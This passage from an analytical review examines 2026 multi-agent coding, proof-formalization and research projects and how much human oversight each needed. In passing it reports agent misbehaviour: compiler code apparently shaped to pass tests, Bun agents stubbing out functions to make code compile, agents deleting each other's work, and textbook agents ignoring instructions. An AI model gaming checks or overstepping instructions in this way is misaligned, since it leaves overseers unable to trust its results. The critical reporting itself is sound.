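Carlini worked mostly on the tests and other feedback for the agents. This meant collecting existing test suites, writing scripts for building open-source programs, watching for the agents' mistakes and designing new tests to catch them. The test program printed only a few lines, because long output takes up space in the model's input. It could also run a quick sample of 1% or 10% of the tests, since agents would otherwise spend hours running all of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents and together covered all the tests. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. Carlini also assigned a few agents to specific jobs, such as removing duplicate code and criticizing the design.

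The post describes the agents as working "without active human intervention", and nobody told them which bug to fix next. But Carlini made some of these changes while the project was under way, which counts as intervention. Before the successful attempt, Carlini had also tried the project with earlier Claude 4 models and seen several get stuck. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, though it couldn't compile any large real program.

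A test suite can replace a human reviewer only for what it tests. Lattner (2026), who built the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the agents' code in *The Claude C Compiler*. The review found a competent textbook design, but also choices that seemed intended to pass tests, and Lattner doubted that the compiler would work well far beyond them. The first major commit (a saved change to the repository) had laid out the basic architecture. If one session wrote it, as seems likely, the other agents inherited a standard division of a compiler into parts and never had to negotiate one. The agents had no internet access, but Lattner concludes that the model's training data clearly included the code of GCC and of LLVM, the project that includes Clang.

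### What the compiler could not do

The agents' compiler called GCC to compile the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because that code must fit within 32 kilobytes and the compiler's own version took up more than 60. It also lacked a reliable assembler and linker, the programs that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, and Carlini's demonstration used GCC's instead. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all its optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits, but the fixes often broke something else.

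Outsiders soon found more problems. The compiler failed on the "Hello world" program in its own instructions on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, because it looked for two standard files in the wrong places. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test, describes this failure and an attempt to build the Linux kernel. All 2,844 C files compiled without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. The tester may have used the new compiler's own assembler for these files, which would help explain why this build failed when Carlini's had succeeded.

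The same test compiled SQLite and ran 42 database operations. Every answer was correct, but the run took 2 hours and 6 minutes, compared with about 10 seconds for a version that GCC had compiled without optimization. One query took about 98% of that time, and without it the slowdown would have been roughly tenfold. *CCC vs GCC* attributes the slowdown to inefficient code repeated a billion times, but it estimates that each repetition was only about ten times slower, while the query took 158,000 times as long. More likely, the compiled database took far more steps than necessary to reach the right answer. That would be a mistake by the compiler that checking only the answers would miss.

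*Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical Chips and Cheese article with real measurements, tested eight standard benchmark programs compiled with Claude's compiler. On average, they lost more than 70% of their speed compared with the GCC versions, and one crashed consistently on an Arm processor.

### How Cursor arrived at planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, gave a much larger team a less testable goal. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published on January 14, 2026, reports that hundreds of agents worked for close to a week on a web browser called FastRender and wrote over a million lines of code. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works" in a post that drew more than six million views.

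The project began with one agent. Lin asked it for a plan and repeatedly told it to keep going, but it lost track of the work and declared success far too early. Lin then started several agents by hand, each on its own part of the plan, but they couldn't communicate. Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the ways Cursor then tried to make agents work together, of which it kept only the last.

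| Way of coordinating | What happened |
|---|---|
| Equal agents claim tasks in one shared file, which they must lock before editing | Agents kept the lock too long or forgot to release it; 20 agents did the work of one to three |
| The same file without a lock; an edit fails if the file has changed since the agent read it | Less waiting, but agents chose small, safe changes and nobody took on the hard parts |
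| A planner writes a plan, an executor gives tasks to workers, and a judge decides whether to continue | Better coordination, but the slowest worker held everyone up and the plan couldn't change partway |
| One executor plans and assigns tasks continuously | It had too many jobs, and began stopping other agents, doing the work itself and finishing early |
| Planners create tasks and further planners; each worker does one task | Cursor kept this design |

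In Cursor's final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. A worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the code and never communicates with other workers. It then reports what it did, with any concerns, to the planner that requested the work, which uses the report to decide what to do next. Cursor also removed an agent that had combined the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

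Carlini's agents also had equal roles and used locks, but they did not stall. This may be partly because each of their locks reserved a single task, whereas Cursor's agents all needed the same file before they could claim anything. Carlini's test suites also supplied hundreds of separate problems to choose from, and the two teams used different models. Given these differences, Cursor's experience isn't good evidence that large projects need a lead agent.

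### A week without steering

Lin puts the week's total at 10 million tool calls (requests to run a command, edit a file and so on), with a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview, reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with roughly 300 on each machine, and that the repository contained nearly 30,000 commits. Even if all of those were made in that one week, the average would be about 180 an hour, so the system was rarely near its peak rate. A screen from the interview shows that after 46 hours, one group working on page styling had finished 232 tasks and had apparently read 12.9 billion tokens, more than six times as many as the whole compiler project read.

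Once a run had started, Lin said, a person could only stop it. This is a stronger claim to autonomy than Carlini's, at least during the run. But people had first divided the browser into several streams of work, each with its own instructions and machine, which the planners then divided further. They had also put the official web standards into the repository and, in earlier versions, told the agents to compare their pages with reference screenshots.

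### What outsiders found in the browser

Two days after the announcement, a programmer tried to build the browser and got 34 errors, then tried the 100 most recent commits and found none that compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). Lin, posting on the forum Hacker News as wilsonzlin, replied that the repository was an "incubator" for the scaffold and that its code could be incomplete for a time. Lin also uploaded a newer version. By January 19 the project included instructions, which Willison used to build a working browser (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). It displayed Google's home page and Willison's site legibly, but with badly styled buttons and misplaced quotation marks.

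The builds broke because Cursor had chosen to let small errors through and rely on other agents to repair them soon afterwards. When it had required every commit to be free of errors, one typo could halt the whole system, and many agents would rush to fix it at once. Under the looser policy, there might never be a moment when everything compiled, even if each error was fixed quickly. A hundred commits is also a short stretch of this project, perhaps half an hour at the average rate. The failed builds therefore don't rule out that some version had worked, although Cursor published a broken one and gave nobody a working one to test.

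A second dispute was over whether the browser had been built "from scratch". The agents had used outside libraries for important jobs, such as arranging elements on the page. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine because it couldn't wait for other agents to finish the one they were building. Lin acknowledged that the unfinished engine had started as a copy of his earlier project. He maintained that the agents had still developed large parts of the browser, such as the text and painting systems. He also told Willison that the instructions had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves.

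Gregory Terzian, a browser engineer who posts as polyglotfacto, considered the design itself unsound. The agents' plan for the rendering loop, which decides when to redraw a page, contradicted the web standard it was supposed to follow, even though the standard was available to them. Terzian argued that people need to make design decisions at every level, leaving agents to produce variations on patterns that experts have approved.

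Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm has measured. The firm sells such analyses, but its result is consistent with Terzian's complaint.

### The work between attempts

Cursor's staff couldn't correct a run, but Lin writes that they changed the initial instructions between runs as the project went on. An early version of the browser had a design that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. Agents asked only to implement the web standards spent their time on features that few sites use, and they neglected speed until people added explicit requirements and time limits. The instructions for a later run included a list of forbidden libraries.

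One of the small changes was to ask agents for 20 to 100 tasks instead of "many tasks", which had led them to create only a few. The agents then became far more ambitious. Lin concluded that the prompts mattered more than the models or the scaffold.

These restarts make "no human intervention" less informative than it sounds. If a person watches a run fail, rewrites the instructions and starts again, the final run may need no intervention because its setup already includes the corrections. This is a reasonable way to develop software, and the same instructions may work again without further help. But almost none of that human judgment would appear in a log of the final run. The system also still needed human help, since according to the first report it required periodic fresh starts to keep agents from drifting.

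### A port with an engineer watching

Jarred Sumner openly supervised the agents that converted Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the agents converted 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026 for about $165,000. Up to about 64 agents ran at once, 16 in each of four copies of the code.

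Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to write each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then wrote a second document on how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents before testing the process on three of the 1,448 files. For most of the work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, so the first agent's explanation could not persuade them.

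The full conversion went wrong within about two minutes because agents were running Git commands that hid or deleted one another's work. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands and restarted the conversion. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating the code then took about two days. None of it worked yet, and the compiler found about 16,000 errors. Some agents, told to make the code compile, replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify.

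For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and, when something went wrong, changed the process that had produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. The existing test suite made this practical because it was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version just as it had tested the Zig one. On one version of Linux, it made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after all tests had passed on every supported system and he had confirmed that none had been skipped.

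Even so, people later found 19 bugs that the conversion had introduced. In one, the Zig code performed a necessary action inside a check. The equivalent Rust check is left out of the released version of a program, so the action ran in test versions but not in the released one. In another, an agent had put in a temporary value that cut the number of filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. Sumner's team has fixed all 19, and Anthropic's coding tool has run on the new version since June.

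The differences between the three projects are easiest to see with the seven questions side by side.

| Question | C compiler | Cursor's browser | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and measure | Carlini, through test suites and real programs | Cursor's staff, with web standards but no complete test | Sumner, through Bun's existing tests |
| Splitting the work | The agents, until Carlini redesigned the kernel test | Staff made the first division, planner agents the rest | Sumner set the stages; the workflows divided files and errors |
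| Roles | Carlini assigned a few special jobs | Staff defined planners and workers | Sumner defined writers, reviewers and fixers |
| Timing | Each agent, in an endless loop | The planners and the scaffold | Workflows that Sumner started |
| Checking | Tests and comparison with GCC | The Rust compiler and the agents | Tests, reviewer agents and Sumner |
| Human action during the run | Added tests and automatic checks | None, except to stop it | Monitoring and changes throughout |
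| What the agents could affect | Isolated copies and a shared repository | A research repository | Code meant for a widely used product |

The Bun project was the most closely supervised, and it was the one that produced software people rely on. Closer supervision may partly explain this, but the Bun agents also used a newer model and had the old program as an exact guide to what every part of the new one should do. They didn't have to invent a design, which is where Terzian thought the browser project failed.

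### What one successful project can show

A working compiler proves that a team of agents can produce one under some conditions, but not how often a team would succeed. If Carlini's attempt were the only one with that model and setup, its success would be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a success rate as low as 5%. Even that lower limit doesn't hold if a company tries several times and reports only the best result. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts produce at least one success about 65% of the time. Carlini and Lin both disclose earlier failures, but neither repeated the final setup to see how much the results varied. Both work for companies that sell the models or tools they were testing.

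A single project also can't show what the team contributed, because there is nothing to compare it with. Carlini did not give a single agent the same tests and $20,000 worth of tokens. The closest comparison for the browser came from its critic, embedding-shapes, who spent three days directing a single agent. That agent wrote a 20,000-line program that displays web pages without any Rust libraries, according to Willison's *4 posts tagged "browser-challenge"* (2026). The comparison is unequal because the program was smaller and a person was in charge throughout, but it weakened the case that a browser needs thousands of agents. Willison, who had been impressed by FastRender, later told the forum user Imustaskforhelp that convincing evidence for large swarms of agents was still missing.

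Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* concedes that Cursor's browser "fell far short of polished software". In July 2026, Cursor came closer to a controlled comparison by having its old and new systems rebuild SQLite in Rust from the documentation alone. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, every version of the new system passed the whole test suite, while the old one got bogged down in conflicting changes. Because both systems had the same task, this is better evidence that the scaffold matters than anything in the browser reports. However, the comparison isolates the scaffold's effect only if both systems used the same models, and Cursor picked a task it knew the old system had struggled with.

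The new system also ran with several combinations of models. The idea, according to *Cursor Agent Swarms*, is to have the strongest models plan and cheaper ones carry out the tasks. Every combination reached 100%, so the cheaper models were evidently good enough for this job. The identical scores don't show which combination would have done best on a harder job, or on a program that, unlike SQLite, the models had never seen in training.

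## Computer-checked mathematics written by agent teams

Sumner's port of Bun passed its whole test suite and still contained new bugs. Agent teams working in mathematics can use a stricter checker, a program called a proof assistant. It checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, so it leaves no untested cases. In 2026, agent teams used a proof assistant called Lean to write a complete version of a graduate textbook and, twice, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

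### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language. Most programming languages sort values into types, such as whole numbers and text, and reject a program that uses one type where another belongs. In Lean, every mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. A small part of Lean called the kernel can therefore check a proof by checking types. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof, and Lean will accept it for the time being, but a finished proof contains no "sorry".

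Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in Lean. This is slow work for people because ordinary proofs skip obvious steps and cite centuries of earlier work, while a Lean proof must include every step and can use only results that have already been formalized. Mathlib, the main community library of these results, had about 2.2 million lines in early 2026.

The work divides well among agents. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a theorem that Huang proved in 2019. If more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an n-dimensional cube are chosen, at least one chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbors. In four dimensions, for example, any nine of the 16 corners include one with at least two neighbors among the nine. The proof depends on four smaller statements about matrices. One agent can prove the theorem assuming all four, while other agents prove the four separately.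 Lean can check each of these five proofs independently, and if it accepts them all, the theorem holds, so no agent has to read or judge another's proof. Teams in the controlled comparisons tended to gain most where they could recognize correct work, which Lean lets them do automatically.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, if someone defines "prime" so badly that no number qualifies, Lean will accept a proof that every prime is larger than a million. Chen and colleagues cite an audit by Bourigault and colleagues in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the originals. False statements are easier to catch. In the work on Huang's theorem, one agent's plan relied on a statement that lacked a condition. A second agent proved the statement false, and the first then added the condition. But a true statement that isn't the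 intended one will pass every check, so people still have to read the important statements, though not the proofs.

### Thirty thousand sessions on one textbook

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 formalized a textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics, a branch of mathematics about counting and arranging things. In a week, they produced 130,000 lines of Lean and 5,900 declarations (named definitions and theorems), including all 340 definitions and theorems that a model had chosen beforehand as targets.

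The researchers credit 30,000 agents with this, but that is the total number of sessions over the week. Each agent received one job, worked on it for about 55 steps on average, and then ended. Carlini's 16 compiler agents would number nearly 2,000 if counted the same way.

| Role | Job | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sketchers | Write a chapter's definitions and statements, leaving out the proofs | 85 |
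| Provers | Fill in missing proofs | 8,704 |
| Maintainers | Work on an item from a shared list of problems | 6,467 |
| Mathematical reviewers | Check that statements match the book | 6,797 |
| Engineering reviewers | Check the quality of the code | 6,805 |
| Triage, scan and progress agents | Update the list of problems and track the targets | 1,188 |

Nearly half of the sessions were reviews, which don't produce changes of their own. Of the other 16,444, about one in five (3,490) ended with a change merged into the shared code. About 6,100 sessions ended early, mostly because of technical faults and restarts, and these used about half of all the text the agents read. About 4,700 more stopped because their task depended on something unfinished. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly $100,000, but they can't be exact because their logs don't show how much of the input was eligible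 for a discount. They think a better scaffold could cut the cost by a factor of three to ten with the same model.

Some of the waste came from agents that could not see what others were doing. Three chapters each defined the same kind of object. After the duplication was discovered, a shared definition was added in a fourth file, but only two of the three chapters were changed to use it. A harder case was the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for rearranging tables of numbers that takes the textbook five pages to define. Agents defined it twice, and both definitions were wrong. Provers then proved the lemmas that happened to hold for the faulty versions, and Lean correctly accepted these proofs because each was valid for the definition it used. Where a lemma was false, provers left comments and counterexamples but did not trace the problem to the definitions.

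The researchers watched the run and changed the prompts, roles and review rules a handful of times. They also paused it a few times and had separate agents write detailed reports on what was blocking the remaining targets. The main system then used these reports. The researchers call their own input "negligible", which is fair for the mathematics, since they deliberately avoided studying it, but understates their part in organizing the work. By their own account, one of these pauses resolved the blocked tasks and raised the success rate.

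They also suggest fixing this with a graph of task dependencies, which they had not built. It would let the scaffold start agents only on tasks that were ready. Their agents often noted dependencies in comments, but the scaffold didn't use these comments and sent blocked tasks out again.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. The proof shows that any solution could be used to build a curve that would have to correspond to a particular modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. It then shows that the required form does not exist.

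In August 2026 a team of dozens of Claude agents formalized a simplified version of this proof. The agents ran on an internal Anthropic model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and wrote about six billion tokens. Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that the result contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. The result is more than five times as long as Mathlib.

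Several earlier attempts had failed. Agents made some progress, then lost track of what the project had finished and what it still needed, and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University group where Prove2Me originated, adds that they duplicated one another's work. The attempt that succeeded ran on Prove2Me, an open platform for formalizing mathematics that Chen and colleagues had built. Its central idea is to store each statement separately from its proof, on what Anthropic calls a card. Work on a card goes as follows:

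1. An agent asks the platform for an unproved statement that is ready to work on.
2. It either proves the statement outright or writes a proof that assumes some smaller statements, which become new cards.
3. Lean checks the proof against the text of those smaller statements, whether or not anyone has proved them yet.
4. When everything beneath a card has a proof, the platform marks that card as proved, and the same rule then applies to the cards above it.

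The links between cards form the dependency graph. An agent that remembers nothing of the previous week can query the graph to find out what remains to be done, which the agents in the failed attempts couldn't do. Keeping each proof in its own file stops agents from overwriting one another. It also saves computing time, because Lean normally rechecks everything that depends on a changed file, even if only a proof in it has changed. Each card has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search to check whether a result has already been proved before trying to prove it.

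Working in isolation led agents to duplicate work. Anthropic asked Claude to assess the finished proof, and Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated, word for word, a statement from another proof file. More than 300 files contained the same basic lemma. The search tool covered the cards, but most of the repetition was in helper lemmas that agents wrote in their own files.

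The graph's contribution to the success is harder to determine, because the evidence is a before-and-after comparison within one project. The later attempt also had new software around Prove2Me and reused some material from the failed attempts, which made up about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. The thousands of blocked sessions in the textbook run make the diagnosis more believable, because a different team had met the same problem and proposed the same solution.

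### What people supplied, and what the agents checked

People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. During the run they encouraged the agents and occasionally set priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". On the sixth day, an agent replied to a human reviewer's remark that part of the proof followed an argument Mazur published in 1977 rather than the better-known one from 1978. The agents had finished that part about five hours earlier, so the remark does not seem to have helped them find the proof.

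The priorities may have mattered more, because thousands of statements were open and choosing which branch to pursue is the kind of decision a lead agent makes in other teams. The published timeline consists of excerpts that Claude mostly selected, so it can't show how many such messages people sent or how closely the agents followed them. People had also chosen the platform after seeing the agents fail without it. And the agents adapted 106 files from two earlier Lean projects by other mathematicians, one of them an effort at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem.

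Within those limits, the agents did a lot of their own quality control. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. On the ninth day, they found a false statement at about ten in the morning, corrected it, and proved the whole branch above it by one o'clock. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine, but another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. The agents were much worse at estimating time. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening.

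Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved on August 17, but it checks cards one at a time, so in principle two cards could each assume the other and both pass. Anthropic's staff therefore recompiled every card, confirmed that no chain of assumptions was circular, and built everything as a single Lean project. Two outside checking tools also accepted the result, and one confirmed that the final statement was the intended one. Because of that confirmation, a badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof could have wasted the agents' time but couldn't have weakened the conclusion. In the textbook, by contrast, each of the 340 targets has to match its intended meaning, and Gloeckle and colleagues had only spot-checked the key ones.

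### A thousand agents without Prove2Me

In November 2026 Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported a second formalization of the same theorem. One lead agent and 999 helpers, running on an early version of Fable 5.2, completed it in 28.7 hours. They used neither Prove2Me nor directions from a researcher. They started with:

- 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line description
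- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
- the definitions that those statements use
- 47 lemmas that the August run had already proved
- the lead and helper roles, with instructions that the lead should divide the problem and assign the parts, and that helpers should ask the lead about unclear tasks

During the run, the scaffold also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. If evenly spaced, they arrived every hour and a half. They contained no mathematics, but they may have kept the lead from stopping too early, which Cursor's first browser agent had done.

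Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed virtual machine with Lean, Mathlib and no internet access. Agents submitted proofs to a shared Git repository, where a grader checked them. They used an ordinary SQL database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Such a database can handle a thousand agents writing at once without letting two claim the same task. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. In earlier trials on one shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart when memory, disk space or processing power ran out. People had fixed problems between attempts, as they had with Cursor's browser.

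### Elapsed time and agent-hours

| | August run | Run reported in November |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Team | Dozens of agents | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Git and a general-purpose database |
| Mathematical starting point | One-line goal, plus existing Lean libraries | 60 statements, their definitions, a sketch and 47 lemmas |
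| Human input during the run | Occasional priorities and encouragement | None |
| Elapsed time | 11 days (about 264 hours) | 28.7 hours |
| Text written | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

The later run finished about nine times sooner but probably used more agent-hours, perhaps several times more. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours add up to 28,700 agent-hours. Anthropic gives the size of the August team only as "dozens". Working throughout, 24 agents would have used about 6,300 agent-hours, and 96 would have used about 25,300. The August team would have needed 109 agents to reach the later run's total.

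Token counts are a better measure of effort. The later team took a ninth of the time because it wrote a third as many tokens, at about three times the combined rate (70 million an hour against 23 million). That gain in speed is small for a team of a thousand agents. If fewer than 100 agents worked in August, each wrote on average at least three times as much per hour as an agent in the later run. Many of the thousand may have spent their time waiting for Lean, for the lead or for work to be ready.

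The later proof is also far shorter, only partly because the August version contains duplication. Boilerplate and copied lines make up about a fifth of the August version, and removing them would still leave about eight million lines, more than four times the length of the later proof.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

The two Fermat runs appear to show that a stronger model doesn't need specialized software. Agents on the earlier model lost track of the project until they had Prove2Me. Agents on Fable 5.2 managed with common tools and no guidance on how to organize themselves beyond the two roles, even though their team was much larger, which should make it harder to keep track. Tianyi Peng, who designed Prove2Me, had since joined Anthropic and helped write the report of the run that did not use it. A wish to promote the platform therefore can't explain the result, though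 a wish to promote the model might. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) describes the run as a show of strength for the launch of Fable 5.2.

But the model, the team size and the starting material all changed together, and each could have produced much of the difference. The 59 milestones are the main parts of a plan that the August agents had to work out for themselves. They also let a large team start on many separate parts almost at once. A thousand agents given only the final theorem would have had little to do until somebody had split it. The definitions, which the later team received as a consistent set before it began, may have helped even more. Gloeckle and colleagues report that people who formalize mathematics often consider definitions the hardest part to write, and their own agents lost a great deal of work to incompatible ones. Anthropic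 had also published the August proof in September, which would have given the newer model a further advantage if any of it reached the training data.

A great deal of work remained, since 60 statements are few compared with the 29,511 theorems in the first proof. So the run shows that a 2026 model can organize a thousand agents through general tools when the main milestones are fixed, but not that the same team could have set those milestones or that Prove2Me wouldn't have helped it.

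A few more runs could distinguish between the explanations. Agents on the older model could try the 60 statements with the same database. If they succeeded, the starting material would probably explain most of the success. Agents on Fable 5.2 could start from the one-line goal, with and without Prove2Me. These tests would be expensive, at close to two billion tokens a run, but a smaller theorem might work just as well.

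Chen and colleagues also say that their data can't separate the effect of better models from that of a better scaffold. On Prove2Me, six agents using two people's consumer subscriptions formalized a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty in 13 days. They produced 151,000 lines, slightly more than the combinatorics project produced in 30,000 sessions. The projects count agents differently and formalized different books, and the Prove2Me agents ran on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than Opus 4.5. DAPLab is less careful when it calls the August proof evidence that agents' environments "matter as much as the models themselves". That run didn't compare the effects of the two, and the November result makes the claim harder to defend for this particular environment.

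### Known proofs and new ones

All three runs formalized mathematics that people had already worked out. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial College project on a five-year grant, praised the August proof. But he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians have accepted the theorem since the 1990s. The proof was news because of how quickly the agents put a long and difficult argument into a form that a computer can check.

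Agents working from a known proof know which intermediate results are true and which of them lead to the goal, so they can divide the work with some confidence that the parts will fit together. Agents looking for a new proof have no such guide. Lean can check whether their arguments are correct but not whether the results are useful, so a team could prove thousands of true statements without getting closer to the theorem it wants.

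In the textbook project, some agents went against instructions and tried to prove a formula for counting domino tilings that the book cites without proof. With no proof to translate, they began building the background theory themselves, in what Gloeckle and colleagues call "broad and very incomplete strokes", and took resources away from the project's targets. Those agents ran on Opus 4.5, and newer models might have managed the proof.

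Formalizing takes more than transcription, and it uses skills that a search for new proofs also needs. The agents in the August run had to decide how to state each result, build areas of mathematics that Mathlib lacked, and find another approach when the expected one failed. On the fifth day, one of them gave up on a geometric argument and used an algebraic theorem of Milnor's instead.

AI systems have also found new proofs. Anthropic contrasts the Fermat result with AI work on the Riemann hypothesis that produced new mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that a large team found a new proof in 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they used 880,000 agent-hours, about thirty times the total for the second Fermat run. This ratio is rough because the 10,000 agents could have all worked at once or, as in the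 textbook project, been 10,000 short sessions.

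## Scientific research run by agent teams

A research cycle starts with a question and a way of judging answers. Someone proposes a hypothesis, designs and runs an experiment to test it, analyzes the result, and revises or drops the hypothesis. Fermat's Last Theorem had already been proved when agents formalized it, but researchers usually start without knowing whether an idea will work, and most of their ideas fail.

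Agents can carry out the whole research cycle most easily when the experiment is a program, such as one that trains a model to predict which molecules are harmful. Such an experiment requires no physical lab work, and its result is a number. Three systems from 2026 work this way, but they differ greatly in how much of their organization is fixed in advance.

### AutoScientists: teams that form and regroup

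Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, describe a group with no lead agent. It normally has nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three are analysts, which propose experiments, and six are experiment agents, which run them. People fixed those numbers and jobs. The agents decide which lines of research to pursue and which agents pursue them:

1. The scaffold opens a discussion on a shared forum. Agents suggest directions, criticize one another's suggestions and vote on whether to keep talking.
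2. When a majority votes to stop, the participating analyst whose name comes last in the alphabet writes the list of teams.
3. On each turn, an analyst adds two proposals to its team's queue. At least one should be bold, and neither may repeat a known dead end without saying what is different. Other agents can object before anyone spends computing time on a proposal.
4. An experiment agent takes a proposal, makes the change to the best program so far and runs it. If the gain is small enough to be chance, the agent runs it again and keeps the change only if both runs beat the old program.
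5. All agents can read the results, and failures go into a list of dead ends. After about ten experiments without progress, an analyst can reopen the discussion, and the agents may regroup.

Nobody intervened during the runs, but the scaffold activated the agents in a fixed rotation, and the rules for proposals and repeat runs contained a good deal of human advice about how to do research. For the biomedical tasks, the prompts also included a list of general kinds of model to consider, written beforehand by a language model.

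The main test was BioML-Bench, a set of 24 tasks in which an agent builds a predictive model from biomedical data. The score is the agent's percentile among public human submissions. The agent team, AutoScientists, averaged 74.40%. The best earlier agent was Autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's single-agent loop, which averaged 66.07% after Gao and colleagues adapted it to these tasks. Both used the same language model and computing time for experiments, but AutoScientists used more tokens.

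| Type of task | Tasks | Autoresearch | AutoScientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | 9 | 46.16% | 64.52% |
| Biomedical imaging | 4 | 39.60% | 45.75% |
| Single-cell biology | 5 | 86.00% | 88.00% |
| Protein engineering | 6 | 96.97% | 96.97% |

Drug discovery accounts for more than four-fifths of the 8.33-point gain, and small differences in score can change the percentile greatly on those tasks. One task is to predict which molecules block hERG, a channel that helps keep the heartbeat regular. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random blocker above a random non-blocker. A score of 0.867 placed at the 86th percentile, while 0.843, from a larger group of agents, placed at the 43rd. Gao and colleagues ran the standard group three times on this task and got 0.867, 0.830 and 0.862. If they had run it only once and got 0.830, the percentile would have been the 43rd or lower,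 and the average over all 24 tasks would have been nearly two points lower. They ran most of the other tasks only once. An 8-point lead is probably too large to be due to luck alone, but its size is uncertain.

### Removing one part at a time

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the system on four tasks. "Separate agents" had neither comments nor shared records.

| Task | Full system | No analysts | No comments between agents | Teams fixed by people | Separate agents |
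|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hERG blocking | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.858 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Binding to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| Language-model training (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9817 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

The full system did best on all four tasks, and the removal that lowered the score most was different on nearly every task. Gao and colleagues conclude that the parts solve different problems, which may be right, but each figure in this comparison comes from a single run. On hERG, the separate agents scored 0.853, the same as the full system's average over three runs. On protein binding, agents that lost both comments and shared records did better than agents that lost only comments. Chance is the simpler explanation because the test set had only 34 molecules, though sharing records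 without comments could be worse than sharing neither. The cell-communication task gives the strongest sign that sharing mattered, since separate agents scored less than half as much as the full system.

The language-model task has the most repeat runs. Agents edit a program that trains a small model for five minutes, and the score is the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. Teams chosen by people scored 0.9833. When the agents chose their own teams but could not regroup, the score was 0.9806. A run that started with the exact teams and hypotheses from the full system's run, again without regrouping, scored 0.9794. Letting agents choose their own teams therefore seems to help. The evidence for regrouping is weaker, because three runs of the full system, which allows regrouping, scored 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, and 0.9794 is within that range.

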